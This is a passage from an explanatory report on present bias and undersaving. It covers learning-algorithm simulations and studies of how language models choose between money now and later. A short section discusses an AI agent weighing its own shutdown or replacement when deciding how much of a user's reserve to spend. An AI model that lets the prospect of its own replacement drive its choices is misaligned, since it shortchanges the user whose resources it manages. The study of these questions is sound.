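Both groups were thirsty, so comparing them shows the effect of immediacy but not of thirst. To isolate thirst, the experimenters would have needed a group that received drinks immediately but wasn't thirsty. The rounds played for money don't provide this comparison, because participants could not spend their winnings until the session was over. The experiment fits Loewenstein's account, but it does not establish that people without an appetite for the reward would have resisted it.

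The money rounds show that people can undersave without any immediate temptation. When Brown fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to students who were learning alone and did not foresee their lapses, β was 0.42 in the first life and 0.78 in the fourth. He assumed for this comparison that β was 1 by the seventh life, and he treats the figures as a rough measure of undersaving, not as evidence of a changing preference. Inexperience can therefore look like severe present bias. Real savers have only one life in which to learn, while developers can run an AI agent through thousands of episodes.

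### Which causes an AI agent shares

Hunger and craving have no obvious counterpart in a trained model. A language model has no bodily state that makes a token more desirable now than in ten minutes, and it does not enjoy using its budget. To the extent that human present bias comes from appetite, an AI agent lacks that cause, though it can repeat impatient people's answers from its training text. It can still undersave through inexperience, as the students did when they played for money.

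An AI agent also faces hazards, since its operator may shut it down, replace it with a newer model or cut it off mid-task. If its unused tokens are then lost, the agent is right to give later uses of them less weight. If such interruptions happen during training, training would preserve this impatience, and would teach it to an agent that started out perfectly patient.

An agent's discount rate for a reserve should reflect the risk that the reserve will stop being useful, which can differ from the risk to the agent itself. Suppose an agent manages a company's cash and has a 5% chance of being replaced each month. Its successor will take over the same account, and the company will have the same bills to pay, so the chance of replacement is no reason to spend the cash. If the agent discounted by 5% a month anyway, it would give a bill due in a year only 54% of its proper weight and would keep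 too little for it. The same discount would be correct for a token allowance that expired when the agent was replaced.

Evolution had less reason to separate these two hazards, because an animal that dies cannot reproduce later. An agent that learned human attitudes to death might treat its own replacement as the end of the task, and so save too little for its user. Population growth, the other part of Robson and Samuelson's formula, matters only for agents that copy themselves, because an agent that doesn't will not fall behind its rivals by waiting.

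Many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, which can make them abandon a plan that was a reasonable response to hazard. Suppose an agent choosing between 50 and 60 units plans to wait for the 60, then starts day 30 with no record of the previous thirty days. It again assumes the initial hazard of 25% a day, values the 60 at 48 and takes the 50. It behaves exactly like the hyperbolic discounter, although it has no appetites and reasons correctly from what it remembers. Schultheis and colleagues note a related limitation in Fedus and colleagues' method, which produces a policy that does not change as time passes. A log of how long the offer had lasted would let the agent keep to its plan.

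A developer can test whether an agent's impatience responds to hazard by guaranteeing that unused tokens will carry over. An agent that was spending early because of the risk of losing tokens should then start to save. An agent that keeps spending at the same rate may not have believed the guarantee, or may have learned to spend early as a fixed habit. Repeating the test after the agent has seen its tokens carry over several times would help distinguish these two explanations.

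## Simulations of agents that learn to save

The students in Brown's experiment needed about four simulated lives, or 120 periods, to learn how much to save. Economists have given similar problems to learning algorithms, which have no appetites and no human text to imitate. These algorithms discount exponentially, so any undersaving comes from how they learn or how far they can look ahead.

### The household saving problem

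A household receives an uncertain income each period, consumes part of its cash and saves the rest at a known return. It cannot borrow, or can borrow only up to a limit. If it has cash x and consumes c, its cash in the next period is

x′ = R(x − c) + y′

where R is 1 plus the interest rate and y′ is the next income. The household wants the highest expected sum of utility, with each later period discounted by a further factor of β. Unless the borrowing limit stops it, the best choice satisfies

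u′(c) = βR E[u′(c′)]

Here u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, and E is an average over possible incomes. If the right-hand side is larger, the household should save more. These studies generally set βR below 1, so the household keeps a reserve only because its income might fall.

No formula gives the optimal rule, but a computer can calculate it very accurately, so researchers can measure a learner's mistakes against it. Allen and Carroll (2001), in *Individual Learning About Consumption*, study a household that usually earns 1 a year but sometimes 0.7 or 1.3, with a discount factor β of 0.95 and no interest. A simple rule does almost as well as the optimal one: consume 1 + 0.233(x − 1.243), where x is the money available to spend, or all of x if that is less. A household following this rule aims to carry over about a quarter of a year's income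 and spends 23% of anything above its target. An optimal saver would pay only 0.3% of a year's income to avoid switching to this rule permanently, but 57% to avoid having to spend everything every year.

### Learning by trial and error

Finding even this simple rule is hard. Allen and Carroll's consumer tries many rules and compares the utility from each. It has to use each rule for a long time to judge it, because overspending this year lowers consumption only a little in many later years, and luck with income hides the difference. A few years of lucky income can make a rule that overspends look best. Howitt and Özak (2009), in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*, report that this consumer needed 1 million periods for a 75% chance of success and 4 million for 85%, even with a tolerance of 5%. Allen and Carroll call such amounts of time "absurdly large".

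Another method makes errors that more experience does not average out. In a 1999 study, Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig credited each rule with the utility that followed its use, plus the discounted credit of the next rule used. Howitt and Özak explain that this method favors rules that apply in good times. Suppose one rule is to spend everything, and it applies only when income is high. High utility follows whenever the saver uses it, so the rule gets credit for the effect of high income. The method performed poorly even when the optimal rule was among the options.

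Howitt and Özak's own consumer learns far faster because it adjusts its rule as it goes, rather than waiting to see how a whole rule turns out. Each period it compares the marginal utility of what it consumed with βR times the marginal utility of what it consumed in the next period. If the later figure is higher, it spent too much, and it adjusts the two numbers in its rule. On a range of problems that included Allen and Carroll's, it converged within 500 periods at least 80% of the time. In most settings the average or median loss was below 2% of consumption after fewer than 10 periods.

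However, this consumer starts out understanding the condition for optimal saving, and it rejects any rule under which it would eventually stop saving or accumulate without limit. It therefore cannot settle on the worst forms of undersaving or oversaving.

Howitt and Özak also found that easier borrowing slowed learning, because it weakened the incentive to find a good rule. An AI agent whose operator tops up its budget whenever it runs out might learn slowly for the same reason. Copying other consumers shortened learning to about 100 periods in some settings. But *Learning the Optimal Buffer-Stock Consumption Rule of Carroll* (2013) reports that neither imitation nor purely adaptive learning produced satisfactory behavior in its simulations. Agents did better when they formed expectations from a mental model that they kept revising.

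### A good saver that learns bad habits

Learning can also make a good saver worse at saving. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, Kaplowitz (2026) starts agents with a nearly correct estimate of what savings are worth and lets them learn from their own experience for 50 quarters.

An employed agent receives 1 a quarter and an unemployed one receives 0.47. Each quarter, an employed agent has a 6% chance of losing its job, and an unemployed one has a 39% chance of finding work. Savings earn about 1% a quarter, β is 0.97, and agents cannot borrow. A neural network with two hidden layers of 80 units estimates V(y, a), the expected future utility of an agent that has income y now and saves a.

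The agents use a form of Q-learning that adjusts V much as temporal-difference learning does. Each quarter's surprise, ε, is β times the difference between the estimated value of the agent's new position and V(y, a), what it had expected. In its basic form, the update to the network's settings φ is

Δφ = λε ∇φV(y, a)

where λ sets the size of the step. Losing a job makes ε negative, so the agent lowers its estimate. The agent always makes the best choice according to its estimates, so its mistakes come from errors in V.

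Kaplowitz split the agents into two groups by their initial savings. After eight simulated quarters, he calculated how much of a transfer worth 0.78 of a quarter's wage the unemployed agents in each group would spend. Those that had started with low savings would spend 50% of it, and the others 34%. Peter Ganong and colleagues had estimated 53% and 29% for American households that received extra unemployment benefits during the pandemic. In a standard model with fully informed households, the figure is about 3%.

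The agents' past unemployment also affected how much they consumed. Kaplowitz scored it from 0 to 1, giving recent quarters more weight but leaving out the latest two. Among agents with the same savings and income, consumption was about 0.04% lower for each 0.01 increase in the score. This effect is about a seventh of the estimate for real households, although the two figures cover periods of different lengths.

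Both results come from the way a neural network generalizes. When an agent loses its job, the update lowers the estimated value of its current savings level most and that of higher levels less. The curve of estimated value becomes steeper near the current level, so an extra unit of savings seems more valuable and the agent consumes less. The curve also bends more sharply, so the value of each further unit falls faster. When a transfer arrives, saving more soon seems hardly worthwhile, and the agent spends much of the money.

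A simplified example from Kaplowitz separates the two changes. Utility is logarithmic, β = 0.96, and the agent estimates the value of savings a as g₁a + g₂a², plus a constant. With 2 units of cash, g₁ = 1 and g₂ = −0.02, the agent consumes 1.08 and would spend 4.3% of a small windfall. With the same cash but a steeper and more curved estimate (g₁ = 1.3, g₂ = −0.05), it consumes 0.88 but would spend 6.9% of the windfall.

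Present bias doesn't fit these results, although it could explain the response to transfers alone. It would make the agents consume more on average, whereas unemployment made otherwise similar agents consume less. Pessimism about future unemployment doesn't fit either. Kaplowitz found that it lowers consumption but also the share of a transfer that an agent spends.

Some of the agents that had been unemployed saved too much. In a separate test, Kaplowitz gave two agents the same savings, then kept one employed and the other unemployed for four quarters. The unemployed agent learned to consume less than the optimum at low levels of savings, while the employed agent learned to consume too much at every level. Across the main simulation, agents still tended to save too little, consuming more than the optimal rule prescribes.

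The gap between the two groups' responses to a transfer is no longer statistically significant if Kaplowitz sorts the agents after 15 or more quarters of learning. The gap closes because agents with high savings have by then moved further from the optimum and also spend about half of a transfer. In one much longer run, most of the systematic error had disappeared by quarter 240 (60 years).

### Saving nothing and saving too much

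In *An Economy of Neural Networks*, Kuriksha (2021) starts agents with a neutral habit of keeping their savings unchanged. Each agent lives for 100 years. For the first 20, it only watches a parent who saves optimally, and then it inherits the parent's wealth. It learns by reviewing remembered years and adjusting its rule wherever saving a little more or less would have been better. It also considers randomly generated situations, which represent other people's experiences or its own thought experiments.

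Kuriksha compares two kinds of learner. The abler kind also has a larger network and a longer memory.

| | Limited learners | Abler learners | Optimal savers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning steps per year | 50 | 200 | – |
| Share of examples from outside own life | 25% | 50% | – |
| Agents with savings below two months' labor income | 15.7% | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| Cost of mistakes, as a share of consumption | 12.0% | 4.2% | 0 |

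The limited learners were six times as likely as optimal savers to have almost no savings, but their average wealth was higher. Some agents saved nothing and others saved far too much, even though Kuriksha capped savings at about twice the most that an optimal saver ever held.

The agents that saved nothing had often stopped learning. Their networks output negative savings, which the program raised to zero because of the borrowing limit. Small changes to a network's settings then had no effect on what the agent did, so the learning rule could not tell which changes would improve the results. A language-model agent is less likely to get stuck this way because it chooses partly at random and so may still try saving.

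Oversavers could still learn, but very slowly. In Kuriksha's utility function, marginal utility is proportional to 1/c², where c is consumption, so the same proportional mistake produces a signal 25 times weaker in an agent that consumes five times as much. Early errors could also reinforce themselves, because an agent that expected to save heavily next year would have less to consume then, which seemed a reason to save more this year.

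Some agents undersaved because they ignored changes in their income, either all changes or only the large, rare ones. In good years they spent the extra money instead of saving part of it. They had started with a rule that ignored income, and they received the highest incomes too rarely to learn to correct it. They had no human examples of inattention to copy.

Agents also made larger mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. Children of wealthy parents had learned little about managing with low savings, and more of them ended life with none. Children of poorer parents were more likely to end up with extreme wealth. An AI agent trained only on tasks with generous budgets could be similarly unprepared for a tight one.

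With enough practice, these failures almost disappeared. In a separate test, Kuriksha gave agents larger networks and trained them for 10,000 steps a year on examples spread evenly over all levels of wealth. After a lifetime of a million steps, their saving rules were very close to optimal.

### Knowing the budget, and seeing only a little way ahead

Agents can learn faster if they don't have to discover how saving works. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents their budget constraint and the probabilities of their future personal incomes. The agents have to learn only about conditions in the wider economy, such as interest rates, from simulated histories. This lets them calculate exactly how a change in saving today affects their later cash, instead of inferring it from good and bad outcomes.

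In a test where interest rates followed a given random process, the learned rule was almost indistinguishable from the exact solution. Training took about 289 rounds and 39 seconds on one graphics processor. Yang and colleagues used 512 simulated histories in a version where the agents' own saving determined the interest rate. The remaining errors were mostly random differences between training runs and did not systematically favour spending or saving. They were largest at high wealth, which agents seldom reached. Using more histories reduced the variation between runs but hardly changed the average rule. Yang and colleagues present the method as a way to solve economic models, not as a realistic account of how people learn.

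Islah and Light (2025), in *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents*, study agents with a different limitation. These agents can forecast economy-wide conditions, such as wages and interest rates, for only a few periods, and they assume that the conditions stay constant after that. They use these forecasts to calculate the best plan for an endless future rather than learning by trial and error. Like the earlier planners that looked a fixed number of steps ahead, they revise their plans without any present bias.

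Short foresight mainly weakened the agents' response to expected changes. The standard deviation of the economy's capital was 0.27 with zero periods of foresight, 0.32 with one and 0.38 with two, compared with 0.48 in a standard approximation that does not limit foresight in this way. Capital is the total of everyone's savings, so short foresight made saving steadier, which is different from making it too low. These agents still plan for their own distant needs, unlike the agent in the first section that overlooked period 3.

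### The designer's discount factor

Researchers set the discount factor for all these simulated savers. Kaplowitz uses 0.97 a quarter, or about 0.89 a year, while Kuriksha uses 0.96 a year. Utility ten years away therefore counts for 30% as much as utility today in Kaplowitz's model and 66% as much in Kuriksha's. Given the same incomes and returns, an agent that learned to save optimally under Kaplowitz's discount factor would save too little under Kuriksha's.

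The simulations test how well an agent learns to meet a standard set by the researcher. If the researcher set β at 0.5 a year, a successful learner would save very little and still score as optimal. Similarly, the argument that rewarding long-run outcomes penalizes present bias depends on the developer's reward giving later periods their full weight.

The simulations cannot show which standard an agent would adopt if nobody supplied one. When a language model helps a household with its budget, the reward it was trained on usually did not include a formula for that household's lifetime utility. Unless the user explains how to weigh spending this year against spending in later years, the model has to rely on what it learned from human text, raters and other tasks.

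## What language models choose when offered money now or later

Researchers can test how a language model weighs the future without instructions by offering it a choice between a small sum soon and a larger sum later. They have tested dozens of models this way, with conflicting results. Two early studies found models less patient than people, while a 2026 study found them several times more patient. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers asked the questions and which people they compared the models with.

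### How choices give a discount rate

Psychologists can estimate k, the impatience parameter in the hyperbolic formula, from a person's choices. For example, a person might be offered $31 today or $85 in seven days. The two sums are equally attractive if 31 = 85/(1 + 7k), which gives k of about 0.25 per day. Someone who takes the $31 has a higher k, and someone who waits has a lower one. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, developed by the psychologist Kris Kirby, contains 27 such offers with a wide range of break-even values of k. The researcher picks the k that fits the most answers and reports the share it fits as a measure of consistency.

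In a study of heroin users, Kirby and colleagues estimated k at 0.013 per day for the control group. At that rate, a reward of 100 in 60 days is worth about 56 now (100/1.78). At k = 0.0025, a recent estimate for a small language model, the same reward is worth about 87 (100/1.15).

### The early studies

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then-new OpenAI models. They offered a choice between 1,000 tokens (here a made-up currency) in one month and a larger number one month to three years later. The larger reward included interest at 5% to 200% a year. They asked in 22 languages and switched the order of the two options half the time.

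GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and the amount made no difference. The model was about as likely to wait three years for 27,000 tokens as for 1,157. Goli and Singh describe its preferences as lexicographic, meaning it compared the dates first and considered the amounts only if the dates were the same. No ordinary discount function fits these choices.

GPT-4 did respond to the amounts, but it chose the later reward only 16% of the time. To estimate its discount rate, Goli and Singh assumed that the probability of choosing the sooner reward is

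P = Vₛ^(1/μ) / (Vₛ^(1/μ) + Vₗ^(1/μ))

where Vₛ and Vₗ are the present values of the sooner and later rewards, and μ measures how noisy the choices are. When the rewards were in US dollars, the best-fitting discount rate was 119% a year, compared with 4% to 30% in studies of people. At 119%, a payment of $2,000 is worth only $914 a year earlier, so GPT-4 would usually take $1,000 instead of waiting a year for twice as much.

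GPT-4's patience also depended on the language of the question. It chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. It was slightly more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future in the present tense. Earlier research had reported the same pattern among people who speak these languages. Because its answers varied so much between languages, GPT-4 does not seem to have a settled discount rate.

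Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately. For each delay, they looked for the immediate sum at which a model switched between the two, and they fitted the discount parameter k to the results. Six of the nine models were excluded because they failed a preliminary test, which required a model to prefer some money to none and to value a reward less as the delay grew. The remaining three all discounted more steeply than people.

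### Two different human yardsticks

The newer estimates seem to reverse these findings. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave Kirby's questionnaire to two small Alibaba models. They estimated k at 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the larger Qwen3-8B, so both looked far more patient than the human control group. One Claude model and one Gemini model also scored 0.0016.

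These results conflict less with the 2023 ones than they seem to, because the researchers compared the models with very different human figures. The table converts the main estimates into today's value of $100 received in six months.

| Respondent | Estimate | Value today of $100 in six months |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the studies used as a benchmark for GPT-4 | 4% to 30% a year | $88 to $98 |
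| GPT-4 (2023) | 119% a year | $68 |
| Qwen3-4B (2026) | k = 0.0025 per day | $69 |
| Qwen3-8B (2026) | k = 0.0016 per day | $78 |
| People, in Kirby's control group | k = 0.013 per day | $30 |

Whether GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B are more or less patient than people depends mainly on which people they are compared with. The two models value the delayed $100 almost equally, but GPT-4 looks impatient beside people who would value it at $88 or more, and Qwen3-4B looks patient beside people who would value it at $30. Part of the difference between the two groups of people may come from the size of the rewards, because people discount small sums more steeply than large ones and all of Kirby's rewards are under $100.

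How the question is asked matters as much. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a second method on the two Qwen models. They kept the immediate sum and the delay from each of Kirby's 27 questions and varied the later sum, up to twenty times the immediate one, until the model's answer changed. With this method, the average k for Qwen3-4B was 0.076, thirty times the first estimate, and the median was 0.018. At the average k, $100 in six months is worth about $7 today.

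For Qwen3-8B the average was 0.084, but the search found a switching point for only 8 of the 27 questions. The switching points it found did not look like the product of a single discount rate, since many differed from the expected amounts by a factor of 100 or more. This had not shown up on the standard Kirby questionnaire, which includes only one later sum for each pair of immediate sum and delay. Qwen3-4B's answers to that questionnaire had been 89% consistent with a single k.

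### Reasoning and instructions

Asking a model to reason before it answers can make it more or less likely to choose the later reward. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to think step by step, it chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, about twice as often as without reasoning. A similar instruction made Qwen3-4B favor immediate money more strongly. It chose $31 today over $620 in seven days, and in one answer it cited inflation as a reason not to wait a week.

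Qwen3-4B's average k (lower means more patient) nevertheless fell from 0.076 to 0.043 when it reasoned, but this average left out the model's most extreme refusals to wait. It covers only questions for which the search found a switching point, and the number without one rose from 1 to 17. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, reasoning raised the number of questions with a switching point from 8 to 12 and hardly changed the average k.

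Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a heroin user. Heroin users in Kirby's study had about twice the k of the control group, and the role raised both models' k by a factor of about 1.6 on the standard questionnaire. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned in this role, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often on the grounds that waiting would help with recovery. It also chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had the same amount at once. It seems to have drawn on advice about addiction instead of imitating how heroin users choose.

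A model's written reasoning does not reliably explain its choice. In one case, Qwen3-4B argued for taking $14 today and then answered that it would wait. In another, it gave almost the same argument for taking $47 immediately whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but chose to wait only for the $925.

GPT-4's explanations often mentioned urgent needs, and Qwen3-4B repeatedly wrote that it could use the money for "immediate needs", though neither model has such needs. An agent without appetites can therefore give the same reasons as people do, and its choices may follow the same pattern.

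In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single instruction can change a model's willingness to wait for money. They gave 12 models a numbered list of choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first choice where the model would wait. From each answer they calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then compared the discount factors of models told to be future-oriented with those of models told to be present-oriented, which could differ by at most 0.33.

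Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which Mazyaki and colleagues class as reasoning models, came close to that maximum. Some other models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and one of Google's models gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave widely scattered answers to identical questions. A discount factor calculated from fixed or scattered answers does not describe how the model weighs money now against money later.

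The two responsive models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster. They favored the future when told to answer as an AI. This flexibility is useful in an assistant that serves both retired people and students. It also means that a questionnaire without such instructions measures a default that one sentence can override.

Reasoning also does not guarantee that a model discounts in an orderly way. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the delay and the premium for waiting, and estimated how each affected the probability of choosing the later reward. Ordinarily, a longer delay requires a larger premium. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B instead required smaller premiums for longer delays. Qwen3-8B showed the normal relationship, though it discounted short delays only weakly. A researcher could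 still fit a discount rate, k, to Qwen3-4B's choices, even though the formula wrongly assumes that the model required larger premiums for longer delays.

This result is surprising because reasoning made models more rational in other parts of the same study. Models that reasoned first answered questions about preferences more consistently. Qwen3-4B also chose between gambles almost exactly according to their average payoffs, so handling probabilities well evidently does not make a model good at handling delays.

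### Choices with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Such choices usually have no right answer, because respondents may value the future as little or as much as they like, so the researchers added a deadline to create one. If the deadline is in one, two or five years, the larger sum arrives too late, and a sensible agent takes the $20,000. Each model answered 960 versions of the question, which varied the deadline, the larger sum, the setting, the labels and the order of the options.

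Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 took the $20,000 in almost every case with a deadline of one to five years. Most of the small open-weight models, which anyone can download, took it less than half the time. Qwen3-4B took it 24% of the time, and when the deadline was two years, it chose the ten-year payment 82% of the time.

Qwen3-4B is too patient, like a household that needs a new roof in two years but locks its money away for ten. The same model had seemed patient on Kirby's questionnaire, but a habit of picking the larger sum would also produce a low k there. A low k is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan for a need that arises at a known time.

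A later version of the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, took the $20,000 about half the time because, with these deadlines, it mostly chose whichever option was listed first. When the order was swapped, it gave the same answer in no more than 6% of cases. Changing the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined this model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt, and found time horizons from seconds to centuries arranged in order. The model represented the deadline but did not use it, a failure closer to inattention than to impatience. In a separate experiment, they added a fixed pattern to the activations, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4 without retraining.

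Rios-Sialer and colleagues also question the Claude models' perfect scores. These models took the $20,000 at every deadline below ten years and switched almost completely to the larger sum at ten. The researchers attribute this to a simple cut-off rather than to reasoning about when the money would arrive. But the larger sum always arrived after exactly ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same cut-off. Offering payments after seven or twelve years would help distinguish the two explanations.

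Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choice depended heavily on the order of the options. It chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% of the time when it came first. Its overall rate of 55% could therefore be mistaken for moderate patience. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year payment about nine times out of ten in either order.

Those two models look much more patient than GPT-4 did in 2023. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 over nine and a half years is a return of about 18% a year. Opus 4.7 accepted that offer 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 accepted it 62.5% of the time. Both always accepted $300,000, a return of about 33% a year. An agent that discounted at GPT-4's estimated rate of 119% a year would have turned down even the $500,000. The sums, delays and prompts differ between the studies, so this is only a rough sign that newer models are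 more patient.

### Patience and preference reversals

A patient agent can still break its plans. With k = 0.0025, a hyperbolic discounter takes $100 today over $110 in 60 days, but prefers to wait for the $110 if both payments are pushed back a year. An agent that discounts exponentially at 119% a year is much less patient, but it never reverses its preference. To detect reversals, a researcher has to offer the same pair of rewards at two different distances from the present.

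Most of the questionnaires do not test whether a model reverses its choice when both rewards are moved further into the future. Kirby's questionnaire always offers the sooner sum today. Goli and Singh always put the sooner reward a month away to keep present bias out of their estimates. Ross and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve, which implies reversals, but they measured every delay from the present and so did not observe any.

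In a direct test, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026, *Behavioral Economics of AI*) asked models to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Each model answered 100 times. People typically take the $100 today but wait for the $110 when both payments are a month away.

| Model | Release year | Answers with a human-like reversal |
|---|---|---|
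| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 93% |

Three of the four models showed the pattern that economists associate with present bias. GPT-4's consistent choices do not show that it was patient, because an agent that took the $100 both times would also count as consistent. The sooner payment was always option A, so a habit of choosing the first option would also have produced consistent choices. That habit cannot explain the other three models' reversals, because they chose A and then B.

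The question detects only fairly strong bias. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter reverses its choice if β is below about 0.91, because it then values tomorrow's $110 at less than $100. An agent with a β of 0.95 would wait both times and appear unbiased. Training is also least likely to remove a bias that small.

A hyperbolic discounter would take the $100 today only if its k were above 0.1 per day. The Claude model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested had a k of 0.0016, less than a sixtieth of that. The two studies may have used different versions of Claude, but a gap this large also suggests that Claude does not apply a single discount curve to every question.

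The reversals in this test are also not broken plans, because the models answered both questions at the same moment and nobody checked 30 days later whether they would still wait. An agent that discounts because of an unknown hazard, as in Peter Sozou's account, could give the same two answers and still keep to its plan, because it would have learned in the meantime that the hazard was low. To observe a broken plan, a researcher would have to let a model choose in advance, then offer it the choice again when the first payment was due, with a record of its earlier decision.

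### More human preferences, more rational beliefs

The reversal question is one of 16 that Bini and colleagues gave to 12 models from 2022 to 2024. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a coin that has just landed heads is more likely to land tails next. Newer models were about 23 percentage points less likely than older ones of similar size to answer the preference questions rationally, and about 27 points more likely to give the typical human answer. But they were about 41 points more likely to answer the belief questions rationally.

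Larger models were also less often rational about preferences and more often rational about beliefs than smaller models of the same generation, although the increase in human-like preferences was not statistically clear. Bini and colleagues suspect that human feedback is partly responsible for the human-like preferences. Experiments that change a model's training can test this more directly.

If the pattern held for saving, more capable models would forecast better but still show human-like impatience. The evidence for this is weak. Only one of the six preference questions tests time preference, and the others concern gambles, unknown odds and whether to drive across town for a discount. The models are also several generations old, so we can infer little from their answers about what current models would choose.

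The questions about beliefs test probability judgement, not whether a model remembers that a bill is due. A separate forecasting task comes closer to what a saver needs. Bini and colleagues showed models a series of past values and asked them to predict the next ones. Smaller models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku expected unusual values to persist longer than they did, as people do, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus estimated the persistence almost correctly. A household that made the smaller models' mistake about its income would expect an unusually good year to last and save too little of that year's income.

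### What the answers measure

No model in these studies received any money, and the answers had no consequences for the models. A person answering a hypothetical question also receives nothing, but can imagine spending the $31 and has experience of running short. Ramsey's point about interest rates also makes such questions an imperfect measure of patience in people. Someone who followed an interest rate of 5% a year would have a k of about 0.00014 per day over short delays. Even the lowest k among models on Kirby's questionnaire was more than ten times as high.

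It is often unclear whose preferences a model is expressing. Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to assume it was a survey participant, and they inserted its agreement to participate into the conversation so that it would not refuse. Its 119% may therefore be a poor guess at how survey participants answer. Ross and colleagues also found that GPT-4's role mattered: its attitude to losses changed in one way when it played a person of a given age and in another when it advised one.

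The questions may also have appeared in the models' training data. Psychologists have used Kirby's questionnaire for decades. Bini and colleagues took their reversal question from the 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which uses it to illustrate hyperbolic discounting. A model trained on text about this example may repeat the well-known human answer without having any tendency to overspend. Bini and colleagues found that such knowledge can influence choices about risk. When they added a summary of famous findings on human bias to an instruction to be rational, the share of rational answers to the related questions fell by about 29 percentage points.

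In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) made memorised answers less useful by keeping the logical structure of each classic test and having GPT-4o fill in new details. The details came from 200 management decisions, such as how much of a budget to spend on advertising a new telephone service. Each test had two versions that differed only in the feature that should trigger the bias. Using 30,000 of these tests, they found each of 30 biases in at least some of 20 models, so models' biases are not limited to famous questions.

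A test of saving could use the same approach by asking an agent to divide a token allowance between a first draft and later repairs, or a repair budget between this month and next. It could present the options in both orders and move both dates earlier or later together. The agent should then carry out the task with a real allowance, because its stated patience may not predict its behavior, as in the games Abels and colleagues studied.

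## Experiments that change how a model is trained

Testing whether training causes or removes impatience requires changing the training and measuring the model again. No published study appears to have trained an agent on long-run outcomes and measured its present bias before and after. The closest evidence comes from studies of other planning errors, risk attitudes, and agents trained with shorter or longer horizons.

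*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,800 economic problems, first with worked answers and then with reinforcement learning. Only 25 of the problems concerned inconsistent choices over time, and they were mixed in with problems about auctions, games and risk. A model could also learn to answer such questions correctly without handling a budget any better.

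*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) shifted a model's advice about taking money now or later by altering its activations. The researchers derived the alteration from short-term and long-term answers to other kinds of questions. The result shows that the model represents something about time that affects its advice, but it doesn't show how training produced that representation.

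*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trains an agent on whole outcomes and also tracks its immediate results. On a coding task with several rounds, the reward for the whole run, the only one used in training, rose by 0.331, while the average reward for single steps fell by 0.097. A present-biased agent would raise its immediate rewards at the expense of the whole run, so this agent may have learned to accept worse results now for better ones later. Another possible explanation is that it grew careless about early attempts because it could correct them.

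### Greedy choices before and after reinforcement learning

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of models before and after training. It tests three of Google's Gemma2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on a multi-armed bandit problem. The model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from 5, 10 or 20 buttons, each of which pays a random reward around its own average. To do well, it must try unfamiliar buttons before settling on one.

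The models stopped trying new buttons too early. With 10 buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them and the two larger ones tried 65%, almost all within the first ten presses. When they did not write out their reasoning, all three tried only 25%. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, meaning that a model sticks to the best of the few actions it has tried.

The smallest model also repeated choices from its own history. When the researchers filled that history with repeated presses of one button, the model chose the most frequent button up to 96% of the time, even if that button gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it remained greedy.

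Knowing the right method did not cure the greed. The researchers asked the largest model to use a standard rule that scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus that is larger for buttons it has seldom pressed. The model identified the highest-scoring button correctly in 87% of cases. In those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the second figure at 64%.)

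Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning for 30,000 updates, rewarding them for what their button presses earned. They trained the smallest model separately on tic-tac-toe, where a draw counts as 0.

| 2-billion-parameter model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 buttons tried | 40% | about 52% |
| Chose the most frequent button (up to 10 repetitions in the record) | 70% | 35% |
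| Average result against a random tic-tac-toe opponent | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Average result against a strong search program | −0.95 | 0.0 |

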